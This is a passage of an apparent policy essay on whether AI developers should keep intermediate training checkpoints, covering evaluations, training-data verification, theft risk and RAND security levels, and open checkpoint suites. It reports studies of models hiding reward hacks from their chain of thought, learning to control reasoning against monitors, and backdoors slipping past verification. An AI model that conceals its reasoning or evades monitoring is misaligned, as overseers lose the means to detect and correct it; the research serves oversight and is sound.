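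The EU code has two levels of testing. During training, signatories run "lighter-touch" tests, which can be automated, at trigger points such as a date, an amount of compute or a stage of development. Before putting the model on the market, they must do a full risk assessment with state-of-the-art tests. The code does not set a number of checkpoints. Each company chooses its own trigger points and justifies them in its safety framework.

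The code is voluntary, but it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2, 2026. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. She objects that companies still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these are decisions. A company's own framework may still become binding. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new legislation increasingly builds such frameworks into reporting requirements.

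System cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's tests, give some idea of how companies evaluate checkpoints. *Scope of testing*, an excerpt from OpenAI's card for its older o1 model, names two checkpoints, one nearly final and one released on December 5. The second was slightly better at following formats and instructions, and OpenAI decided that its earlier test results still applied. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a newer example from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Google compared the beginning and end of a small training run that had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and found that the share of hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning had more than tripled. This run was not part of any production model, so it can't show how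 the behavior developed in Gemini 4 itself. Neither passage describes a series of dangerous-capability tests over a whole run.

A test in the middle of training can also give a falsely reassuring result. Besides the handicap snapshots had in *EvoLM*, a snapshot from pretraining has not yet learned to follow instructions, so it may fail a test it has the knowledge to pass. A high score on a dangerous task is alarming, but a low one is weak evidence of what the finished model can do. Evaluators can get a fairer result by first giving the snapshot a short final run at a falling learning rate and some post-training, but this creates another capable version that the company has to guard or delete.

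The company doesn't need to keep the checkpoint for long after a test of this kind. The code's rule on trigger points requires the test but contains nothing about storing the weights. Still, it would be sensible to keep the checkpoint until the finished model has been fully assessed. If that model is much better at some dangerous task than expected, evaluators can go back to the last checkpoint and find out whether the ability is new or whether they missed it the first time.

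### Finding the stage at which a behavior arose

Evaluators sometimes find a worrying property in a finished model and want to know which part of training produced it. A current example involves the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring this text can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers, so if some stage of training makes the text less informative, developers would like to know which one.

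OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), provides similar evidence from tests before deployment.

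OpenAI's summary sorts these effects by stage but doesn't list the checkpoints behind them. To separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning within one model, researchers need at least the base model (the state at the end of pretraining) and the states before and after reinforcement learning. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* examines whether a model follows hints in a question and discloses this in its reasoning, using only four public checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3. One is from the end of pretraining, and the others are from the end of each of three post-training stages. An earlier study by the same researcher tested eleven finished models, so it could show that the behavior was common but not where in training it arose.

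Taking the answer from someone else's model is risky. In March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* reported that a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model became worse at controlling its reasoning across successive checkpoints of reinforcement learning on math. OpenAI presented the study as good news and wrote that control falls quickly with more post-training. Eight months later, OpenAI researchers found that reinforcement learning can also make models better at controlling their reasoning.

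Both results may be correct, since the later one is only that an increase is possible, and the training data may explain the difference. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) studied a related claim in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, that models' reasoning becomes more informative early in reinforcement learning. They found across several families of models that this depends strongly on the training data, and that a model can get better at reasoning without becoming more transparent. So a company that wants to know how reinforcement learning changed its model has to test the model before and after.

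For this use, the company should keep the checkpoint from the end of each stage, because evaluators often notice a behavior only after the stage that caused it is over. If they know in advance what they want to measure, they may not need the weights. For example, draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks companies to publish how their base models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, relates to what the later models can do without written reasoning. A company could record the perplexity at the end of pretraining and still publish this comparison after deleting the base model.

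### Verifying a developer's account of its training

A regulator may want to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer might have used forbidden data or more computing power than it reported, or skipped safety training it claimed to have done. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a protocol for such checks. The developer gives a verifier a "training transcript", which consists of the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints ending in the final weights. The verifier's tests should let it almost always accept an honest transcript and reject a false one. Unlike other evaluators, the verifier needs checkpoints from the whole run.

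The protocol has to begin before training does. The developer calculates a hash of every training example, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the example changes. It combines these into a random seed:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, ∘ means joining them end to end, and r is a random number that the developer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If a developer later replaces a single document in the report, the seed changes, and the data order becomes completely different and won't match the checkpoints. This prevents a developer from working backward from the finished model to an innocent-looking dataset.

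The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint really came from the data reported for it. Language models briefly memorize some of what they have just read, so their loss on a recent document is slightly lower than on a comparable new one. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, and then decline slowly. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and in Pythia models. It was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

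The same scores help to reveal skipped data. The verifier looks at how much each score rose between two checkpoints and finds the level below which the lowest 10% of held-out documents fall. Few documents that the model really trained on should be that low. The verifier then calculates:

λ = share of reported documents below the level ÷ share of held-out documents below the level

If 2% of the reported documents are below the level, λ is 2/10 = 0.2, so the developer skipped at most about 20% of the reported documents. If 10% are below it, λ is 1, and the developer may have skipped all the reported documents. A high λ is only a reason for the verifier to look more closely.

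Added data is harder to find because the verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about. Instead, it measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, since extra training usually moves them further. If a distance looks suspicious, the verifier repeats that segment of the training and compares the result with the reported checkpoint. It also repeats some segments at random, in case the developer added data to every segment and made all the distances equally large. A repeat never matches exactly, so the verifier accepts an error below a set tolerance.

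The researchers simulated several kinds of cheating with the GPT-2 model, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000:

- When they joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the distance between checkpoints jumped, and the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data.
- When they invented checkpoints by blending two real ones, the loss on held-out data looked normal, but the memorization pattern was missing.
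- When they skipped 5, 50 or 95% of the data, λ separated even the smallest cut from honest training.
- When they added 50% more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5% of a different kind (computer code), memorization scores showed nothing, but the weights moved noticeably further.

The tests that only calculate losses add 1.3% to the compute used for training. The verifier calculates losses for four samples, each equal to 1% of the data, and a loss calculation takes about a third as much compute as a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. If the verifier also repeats some of the training, each repeated segment adds another 5.6% of the original compute when there are 18 segments, but would add only 0.5% if there were 200. A company that wants to store fewer checkpoints would therefore increase the compute needed for verification. Each repeat would normally also need the optimizer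 state from the start of the segment.

The protocol has serious gaps. It can miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, which may be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behavior). It can also miss small direct changes to the weights, and a developer might disguise extra training by secretly lowering the learning rate. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the tests are provably secure. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of the data during training, so no one can fix its order in advance. This is a large omission because OpenAI now treats reinforcement learning as the stage that most needs caution.

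Choi and colleagues also leave open how to protect the developer's secrets. The protocol assumes that the verifier may see the data, code and weights and will keep them safe. For a model with a trillion parameters, 18 checkpoints in a 16-bit format come to 36 TB of weights, and sending them to a verifier would put a copy of every checkpoint outside the company. They suggest that the developer could instead hand over only hashes and supply the real files on a secure cluster during the check. The verifier could then use the hashes to confirm that the files hadn't changed since the developer submitted them. But if the developer runs the cluster, the verifier must be sure that the machines report accurate results, and if the verifier runs it, the weights still leave the company.

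In this case the developer has to keep the checkpoints until the verification is finished, because a hash is useless without the file it came from. The developer may not have to keep all of them until the end of training, though. Most of the tests compare two neighboring checkpoints, so a verifier working alongside the developer could probably check each segment as it finished, and the developer could then delete the older checkpoint. This would be safer, but no one could later recheck the training run with a better test.

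### Keeping the weights or only the scores

The main argument for keeping a checkpoint is that its scores measure only what evaluators tested at the time. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought, and that no one knew this at its release because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. Researchers could find out later because the model was still available, but they couldn't have learned it from a deleted checkpoint's old scores.

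Companies also discover training mistakes after the fact. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, which could teach a model to hide its intentions. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. The reviewer thought the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern. Investigators need the model from both before and after the mistake to measure such an effect directly.

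Deleting the checkpoint ends the risk that someone will steal it, but recording its scores does not. Under the EU code, a company has to protect a model until it has published the weights or securely deleted them. The code exempts models that are less capable than one anyone can download. If regulators apply the same rules to checkpoints, which the code doesn't specify, keeping an old one will become less of a burden as open models improve.

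The company should also keep the questions, the settings and the model's full answers, because they make the scores more useful. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says that evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. A score alone from a deleted checkpoint has the same problem, and nobody can repeat the test. With the full records, evaluators can reanalyze old answers using a new method, although they can't ask a deleted model new questions. A comparison like Google's may need only these records if the company saved the model's output during training.

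Such records are probably enough for most snapshots from routine capability tests once the finished model has passed its assessment. Each of these snapshots is similar to another, and the most capable are nearly as dangerous if stolen as the final weights. Checkpoints from the end of pretraining and from before and after reinforcement learning are harder to replace with records, because evaluators will need them for questions no one has thought of yet.

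## How stored checkpoints affect the risk of theft

Keeping even a few checkpoints adds security risk. A company can estimate that risk roughly from the chance that someone breaks into a store of weights in a given year and the harm that would follow. Extra copies mostly raise the chance of a break-in, while extra versions mostly raise the harm. The harm probably grows less than in proportion to the number of versions, because a thief can do most of the damage with the best one.

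### Costing a decision

Suppose a store of weights has a 2% chance of a breach in any one year. If a company keeps the same weights in n such stores, and the breaches are independent (one makes the others no more likely), the chance of losing at least one copy is:

chance = 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

If each store holds a copy of the model and has an independent 2% chance of being robbed, the chance that at least one of ten stores is robbed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A thief needs only one copy, so the company is about nine times as likely to lose the model as it would be with a single store. If it keeps 150 versions in one store, the chance stays at 2%, but a successful thief gets all 150.

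Multiplying the chance of theft by the harm puts the two choices on one scale. The harm figures in the table below are assumptions. Theft of the final weights counts as 100 units. Theft of the earlier versions adds 20 units if the thief also gets the final weights, but counts as 90 units on its own, because the latest of these versions is nearly as good as the finished model.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of a breach | Harm | Expected harm per year |
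|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights in one store | 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| Final weights and 150 earlier versions in one store | 2% | 120 | 2.4 |
| The same, with more people given access | 3% | 120 | 3.6 |
| Final weights in one store, earlier versions in another | 2% for each | 100 and 90 | 3.8 |
| Final weights in ten stores | 18.3% | 100 | 18.3 |

The 150 versions would have to make a theft about nine times as harmful before they added as much risk as the ten stores. In this example, giving more people access also adds more risk than the versions do. A company that opens its archive to a new research team should therefore count the team's access as part of the risk of keeping checkpoints.

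The separate archive in the fourth row looks bad only because it contains late checkpoints. If the company removed those, and theft of the rest would cause 5 units of harm, the total would fall from 3.8 to 2.1.

The result also depends on time and on how many places already hold the final weights. A 2% yearly chance of theft adds up to almost 10% over five years but only about 1% over six months. A company that serves its model from ten equally secure sites has an 18.3% chance of having it stolen in a year, and an eleventh site for research would raise this to 19.9%.

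The 2% figure is only a convenient assumption. RAND's levels describe which attackers a system can "likely thwart" and do not give a yearly rate, and a company's own estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of five. The comparison between arrangements is more reliable than any of the totals because an error in the basic rate shifts every total in the same direction.

### Where the independence assumption fails

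Ten stores that belong to one company are rarely independent. They probably use the same operating system, login system and encryption software, so one flaw could give an attacker access to all of them. In its 2024 report, RAND explains that flaws in widely used software are hard to find, but an attacker who finds one can easily reuse it. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, a program that encrypts a lot of internet traffic.

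Shared flaws make the 18% figure too high. If all ten stores always failed together, the chance of the model being stolen would be 2%, the same as with one store. But shared flaws also make it less useful to split different versions between stores. If a company keeps its early and late checkpoints in two separate stores, a thief has a 0.04% chance of getting both in the same year if the stores are independent, and a 2% chance if they share every weakness.

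The security of each store can matter more than the number of stores. Suppose a company has one good store with a 2% chance of a breach and a researcher's forgotten server with a 20% chance. The combined chance is 1 − 0.98 × 0.80, or 21.6%, which is higher than the combined chance for ten good stores. This is why RAND warns about "additional (less secure) copies of the weights", which can undo otherwise comprehensive protection.

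The formula also treats breaches as accidents, like fires. An intelligence service would look for the weakest store, and what it learned from a failed attempt would help with the next. An employee with access to several stores is a single point of failure for all of them.

A shared supplier is also a risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in the AI newsletter *AI #192*, reports that security testers got into Anthropic's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, through flaws in third-party products, and that OpenAI also relies on Slack. The testers took no weights, but hostile intruders could have used the same access to study or impersonate the people who guard every store of weights.

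Companies underestimate the risk of theft when they count layers of defense without allowing for flaws the layers share. If an attacker has to get through two independent layers, each with a 10% chance of failing, the chance of success is 1%. With four layers it is 0.01%. But if there is also a 1% chance of a flaw that defeats all four at once, the attacker's chance is about 1%, a hundred times higher. RAND calls for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. To count as independent, each layer has to hold even if all the others have failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if one fails, they treat the whole system's security as having failed.

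### RAND's storage rules at each level

RAND's rules restrict where copies may be and who may make them. They don't set a maximum number of versions.

| Level | Where the weights may be | Copies for research |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Mainly with standard cloud providers | No specific limit |
| SL2 | On servers only, with strong encryption | Allowed, even untracked, if every copy meets the SL2 rules |
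| SL3 | In a few centrally managed locations, on dedicated machines | One location may serve research, but researchers can't add copies |
| SL4 | In physically separate set-ups with a few controlled connections | Several set-ups may each hold a copy |
| SL5 | On a completely isolated network or in special tamper-proof devices | Research with direct access to the weights takes place on the isolated network |

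SL2 allows researchers to copy a checkpoint to another server for an experiment without telling anyone. The company must either block copies that break the rules, such as one on a laptop, or regularly search its network for them. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's summary of SL2, where RAND calls it critical to gather all copies on a limited number of controlled systems. The rule allowing these copies may be a concession to how researchers work, but it is risky because SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

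The change at SL3 is large. RAND's examples of permitted locations are one copy each for training, research and production. If each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 5.9%. Each additional full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security. The machines that store the weights can't run less secure applications or be shared with other organizations. A checkpoint archive can meet these requirements if it serves as the research location instead of adding a fourth.

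SL4 requires physical separation from the outside world. The protected set-up can be a single machine or an entire data center, and RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this separation. At SL5, RAND expects companies to train models, and do at least the research that needs direct access to the weights, on a network with no outside connection. For production, it proposes sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but can't output its weights. In 2024, it knew of no such device.

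Archived checkpoints are easier to isolate than a production model. RAND notes that frontier models are hard to isolate because customers need them online at all times. Customers don't need archived checkpoints, so a company could protect its archive at a higher level than its production model. This would help a great deal with a version that has no counterpart in production, such as one without safety training, but little with a checkpoint nearly identical to the production model, since a thief could steal that model instead.

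The rules also exclude research on smaller models. RAND says that its "research environment" mainly covers work on trained large-scale models, so a company that trains a one-billion-parameter model to study how learning works could keep hundreds of its checkpoints on ordinary servers without breaking the rules. This exemption makes sense only while small models are harmless, and RAND warns that much smaller models may one day have dangerous capabilities.

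Early checkpoints of a large model are as big as the final weights but can do very little. RAND allows a company to base protection on the assessed risk of each model, or to protect potentially risky models by default until someone has assessed them. Under the second approach, a company would guard early checkpoints like the rest until a test shows that they are harmless.

### The value of a checkpoint at each stage

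A thief who steals a checkpoint from partway through a run still has to pay for the rest of the training, or at least for some substitute. If the whole run costs C and the checkpoint comes after a fraction f of it, the remaining cost is:

remaining cost = (1 − f) × C

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and newer models probably cost much more. At that price, a thief who stole a checkpoint from 1% of the way through training would save less than $1 million and still have to spend about $77 million to finish. The remaining cost would be $39 million at the halfway point and $7.8 million at 90%. The thief would also need suitable data and training software, and anyone with the money, data and software could nearly train a model without stealing one.

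The formula overstates the remaining cost for late checkpoints because the thief doesn't have to finish the run as planned. The late snapshots in *EvoLM* seemed to be missing mainly the final period of small training steps, which a thief could replace with a short run on other data. If that run took 2% of the original compute, it would cost about $1.6 million in this example. A checkpoint from the last third of pretraining is therefore worth much more to a thief than the formula implies, and a company should guard it like the finished base model.

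The thief would then have to do the post-training. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights describes post-training methods as typically cheap, and warns that small teams or even individuals could use them to improve public base models. A stolen base model would be a better starting point than a public one. However, RAND's examples are training on human preferences and light fine-tuning. Frontier companies now also do very large reinforcement-learning runs, like the one OpenAI put on hold in August 2026. A thief with only the base model would have to go without that training or pay for it.

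If a company does its safety training last, the checkpoint from just before that training is more dangerous to lose than the base model, because it has nearly all of the finished model's abilities and seldom refuses a request. A capable thief can remove safety training anyway, so stealing this checkpoint only saves some work, but that matters more to a criminal group with little expertise in AI. Many companies mix safety training with the rest of post-training, so they may have no such checkpoint unless evaluators ask for one.

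A thief who stole checkpoints from both before and after safety training could compare them to find out what the training changed. Researchers make the same comparison to find the features that fine-tuning has altered.

| Checkpoint | Value to a thief | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining | Very low | Almost all of the training |
| Late pretraining | High | A short final run, then post-training |
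| End of pretraining | High | Post-training |
| After most post-training, before safety training | Highest | Almost none |
| Final weights | Very high | Removing the safety training |

Optimizer state adds little to any of these, because continuing the original run exactly is useful only with the original data and code. Its large size also offers little protection, since a thief can copy the weights without it.

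The large size of model weights protects them from theft less than it seems to. RAND's 2024 report notes that models still work fairly well with only 4 bits per weight, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Together, these reductions would shrink a trillion-parameter model from 2 TB at 16 bits per weight to 125 GB. A thief who could smuggle out 100 GB a day would need 20 days for the full file but just over one day for the reduced version. RAND advises security teams to assume that the effective size is at most a tenth of the actual size.

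A thief with a slow connection would probably take only the best checkpoint, because copying an archive of 150 checkpoints at 2 TB each, or 300 TB in total, would take more than eight years at 100 gigabytes a day. A thief could get the whole series by stealing the disks or by copying a backup through a fast connection. The estimate of 20 extra units of harm in the first table should therefore depend on whether the archive is exposed to either kind of theft.

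### Whether a series reveals how the model was trained

A series of checkpoints could also give away trade secrets. RAND's 2026 report calls these "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Stolen weights let a thief use one model immediately, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward, if the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. According to RAND, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods were a year behind would need about three times as much computing power for the same result.

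RAND notes that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. The final weights show a good deal about the architecture, for example. RAND's remark is about weights in general, so what a series would add is a matter of inference, but researchers' own methods suggest several possibilities:

- The distance that the weights moved between checkpoints could show roughly how the learning rate changed and when a new stage of training began.
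- The memorization scores that Choi and colleagues developed for verifying training could show when the model had read a particular document, if the thief already had a copy of it.
- Checkpoints from before and after a post-training stage could show what that stage achieved.
- The optimizer state could show which quantities the optimizer tracks, and so whether the company uses an unusual one.

A thief who stole the checkpoints would still not know how the company cleaned its data, which ideas had failed, or why it had chosen one setting over another. The files that researchers want along with the checkpoints, such as the data order and the learning-rate schedule, are more revealing. The data order shows directly what the model learned from and when, and a learning-rate schedule fits on one line. RAND warns that some insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen,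 so limits on large transfers would not protect them.

Researchers need the schedule and the data order to interpret a checkpoint, but a company doesn't have to store them with the checkpoint. For the third of its five levels of insight security, RAND recommends bringing sensitive pieces together only when a job needs them. A company could keep the weights in one system and the training records in another, and let an approved experiment read from both. An intruder who got into only one system would then have either the weights or the records, but not both.

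The danger from a series also fades with time. RAND says some methods give a company an advantage for only a few weeks, while others remain valuable for years. Checkpoints from a model that is several generations old mostly reveal methods that competitors have since discovered or replaced, but they may be as useful as ever to someone studying how models learn. A company worried mainly about its methods therefore has good reason to restrict a series for a few years rather than delete it.

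### How well companies protect weights now

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and adds that Reuters couldn't verify the report. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal groups but can't rely on stopping hackers who work for a capable government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level.

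Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair point about precision, since outsiders can overlook both protections and weaknesses. But it does little to challenge the main conclusion, because Anthropic had said something similar itself. According to Faisal, Anthropic described its security in its August 2026 risk report as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers with chains of previously unknown software flaws, "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It also said that no frontier developer met that standard.

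The rating suggests some progress since May 2025, when Thiergart thought most frontier companies were finishing SL2. Further progress will be harder. Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow their work on new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do much more and the government should require it.

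Given these reports, a 2% yearly chance of theft may be reasonable for criminals, but it is probably too low for a state that makes a serious effort. Extra copies still matter even if such a state could steal the final weights. If it had a 50% chance of stealing from one store, ten independent stores would raise the chance of at least one theft to 99.9%. Extra copies stop mattering only when the first theft is almost certain. Extra versions in the same store don't raise the risk in this way, because an attacker who reaches them has already reached the final weights.

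A company's overall security rating is also weak evidence of how well it protects its archived checkpoints. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) notes that the level applies to each company, not to its individual models. A company near SL3 could still have old checkpoints on a server that barely meets SL1. Anyone setting a checkpoint policy should therefore find out where existing checkpoints are stored before deciding how many more to keep.

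## Whether open checkpoint suites can replace frontier checkpoints

Anyone can already download a public checkpoint, so researchers who use one add nothing to the risk of theft. If researchers could answer all their questions with open suites, a frontier company could delete most of its own intermediate checkpoints and lose very little. Whether they can depends on what the suites contain and on how far findings from small open models apply to large closed ones. The evidence that open suites are enough is fairly good for studying the broad course of pretraining but thin for post-training. Researchers also can't use them to learn how a particular company's closed model acquired a particular behavior.

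### What the suites contain

The table lists the main suites, with sizes in millions (M) or billions (B) of parameters. It gives the sizes that recent studies used or described, and some of these families also include larger models.

| Suite | Sizes | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Stages | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M to 12B | 300 billion | 154 per model, very close together at the start, then every 1,000 steps | Pretraining | The Pile, public in training order |
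| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | As Pythia | Nine extra runs for each size | Pretraining | The Pile |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 13B | Over 1 trillion | Several before step 1,000, then at most 1,000 steps apart early on | Pretraining in stages | Public mix |
| OLMo 3 | 7B and 32B | 5.9 trillion | None between steps 0 and 1,000 | Three pretraining stages and several kinds of post-training | Dolma 3, a mix of web text and academic data |
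| LLM360 Amber and Crystal | 7B | Over 1 trillion | 360 for Amber; Crystal's come in separate phases | Pretraining | Mostly ordinary text for Amber, more code for Crystal |
| BLOOM | 560M to 7.1B | 350 billion | 8 per model, often 50,000 or 100,000 steps apart | Pretraining | ROOTS, with 46 languages |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2 trillion | Every 40,000 steps, or 94 billion tokens | Three stages | Mainly FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb-2 and DCLM |

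Pythia is still the best of these for studying the start of training. Each model has one checkpoint from before training, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and 143 more at intervals of 1,000 steps. As *Learning to Read Out* points out, all the models read the same data in the same order, so a difference between the 160M model and the 12B model can't come from the data. EleutherAI also distributes the text in that order, which helps researchers trace a behavior back to particular documents.

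Pythia's main weakness is its age. The models date from 2023 and were trained on 300 billion tokens, nearly all English. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) gives training totals of 11.2 trillion tokens for Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and about 36 trillion for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models. Those totals are about 37 and 120 times Pythia's.

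OLMo 3 covers more of a modern model's training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes four variants of it: a base model, one that follows instructions, one that reasons before it answers, and one for research on reinforcement learning. Researchers have already used OLMo 3's post-training checkpoints to study how models disclose or control their reasoning. The comparisons below don't include larger open runs, such as a 65-billion-parameter model from LLM360.

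### Missing and damaged checkpoints

The number of checkpoints in a suite matters less than where they fall. *Learning to Read Out* studies how a model's readout develops, which required closely spaced checkpoints around step 1,000. The researchers chose Pythia and OLMo 2 and rejected nine other suites:

- OLMo 3 has no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, and the original OLMo 7B has fewer there than OLMo 2.
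- TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint comes at step 5,000, after 10 billion tokens. OpenLLaMA's also begin after step 1,000.
- SmolLM3 and the Tri models from Trillion Labs have very long intervals between checkpoints.
- Cerebras-GPT has no documented schedule for its early checkpoints.
- Amber's checkpoints have numbers from 0 to 359 instead of training steps. Crystal's come in separate phases and need special loading code.

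Some of these objections apply only to that study. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 3, Amber and Crystal in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* because they needed only about 20 checkpoints spread over the first trillion tokens of training.

A suite that starts late is useless for other questions, such as how induction heads form. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, these heads formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. If they form equally early in TinyLlama and SmolLM3, they were already present at those models' first checkpoints, at 10 and 94 billion tokens respectively. Even Pythia is marginal. It was trained on about 2 million tokens per step and has checkpoints at roughly 2, 4 and 6 billion tokens, so only one falls inside that window.

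Missing early checkpoints can also change a result without any sign that something is wrong. *Learning to Read Out* sorted the features of Pythia-1B's readout by when they were strongest. With all 32 selected checkpoints, 24% of the features peaked early and then faded. Without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%. Someone working with a suite that starts later would conclude that such features hardly exist.

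Shirin Abkenar and colleagues had the same problem with OLMo 3. To study when models learn word forms, they compared, for example, the probabilities of "books." and "book." after "I love". In Pythia, the correct forms began to gain before 100 million tokens, or about step 50, and leveled off between 1 and 10 billion tokens. OLMo 3 seemed to follow the same course, but the researchers couldn't tell when the learning began because its developers have not released checkpoints from near the starting point.

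BLOOM also has gaps and faulty files. Holmström and colleagues found that 10 of its 40 intermediate checkpoints form five pairs of identical files. For example, the 560M model's checkpoints labeled as steps 10,000 and 500,000 are identical, as are the 7.1B model's checkpoints labeled as steps 100,000 and 200,000. Since nobody could tell which label was right, they dropped both files in each pair. Anyone who missed the duplicates might report that the 560M model had barely changed between steps 10,000 and 500,000. Comparing file hashes is a quick way to find duplicates and is worth doing with any downloaded suite.

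Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, had already excluded two apparently corrupted checkpoints from each of these two BLOOM models. They were studying whether a multilingual model stores "house" and "casa" separately or as one concept. As the 560M model trained, the same neurons increasingly responded to a concept in different languages. At step 1,000, a classifier could identify the language of a text well from any layer. By step 400,000, its accuracy at the first layer had fallen to 57%.

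BLOOM's checkpoints were too far apart to show these changes in detail, so Riemenschneider and Frank trained their own model, with about 257 million parameters, on text in 16 languages. They saved a checkpoint at every power of two and every 5,000 steps. Training a small model is a good option when a question doesn't require a capable one, because the researchers choose the data and the checkpoint schedule. They can also change one setting and train again, which no stored checkpoint allows. *Learning to Read Out* did this with four 31M-parameter models, each trained in about 21 hours on a single GPU.

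### Which findings carry over

Even a complete suite is a good substitute only if large models learn in a similar way to small ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, tested this on more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They measured the probability that each model gave to words in ordinary sentences, and asked how well three simple quantities could predict it. These were how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it in the training data (its 5-gram probability), and how close its meaning is to the rest of the context. At each checkpoint they fitted this equation:

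log P(word) ≈ a + b₁ log(frequency) + b₂ log(5-gram probability) + b₃ (similarity)

All the models went through the same phases. At first b₁ rose sharply, which means the models mostly followed the general frequency of words. Then b₁ fell and b₂ rose as the models made more use of the preceding words. Finally, both leveled off.

The phases also appeared outside transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Michaelov and colleagues trained 18 small models of three architectures on the same text in the same order. From step 80 on, the word probabilities of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.93, even when their architectures differed.

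The timing was much less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but among GPT-2 models of two sizes, the larger ones went through them later. A researcher with only the Pythia suite would have predicted the opposite for GPT-2.

The agreement also covers only part of what a model does. When b₁ peaked, the three quantities explained 86 to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. They explained less as training went on, and the drop was greatest in the largest Pythia models, which by then outperformed the small ones on standard benchmarks. The common pattern is therefore least informative about the most capable models. For architectures other than transformers, the evidence comes only from models with 130 and 169 million parameters trained on about 2 billion tokens.

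Liu and colleagues looked at skills instead of word probabilities. They gave models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters 91 short tasks, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers right, then compared the order in which different models learned the tasks. Ignoring ties, the rank correlation between two orders is:

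ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

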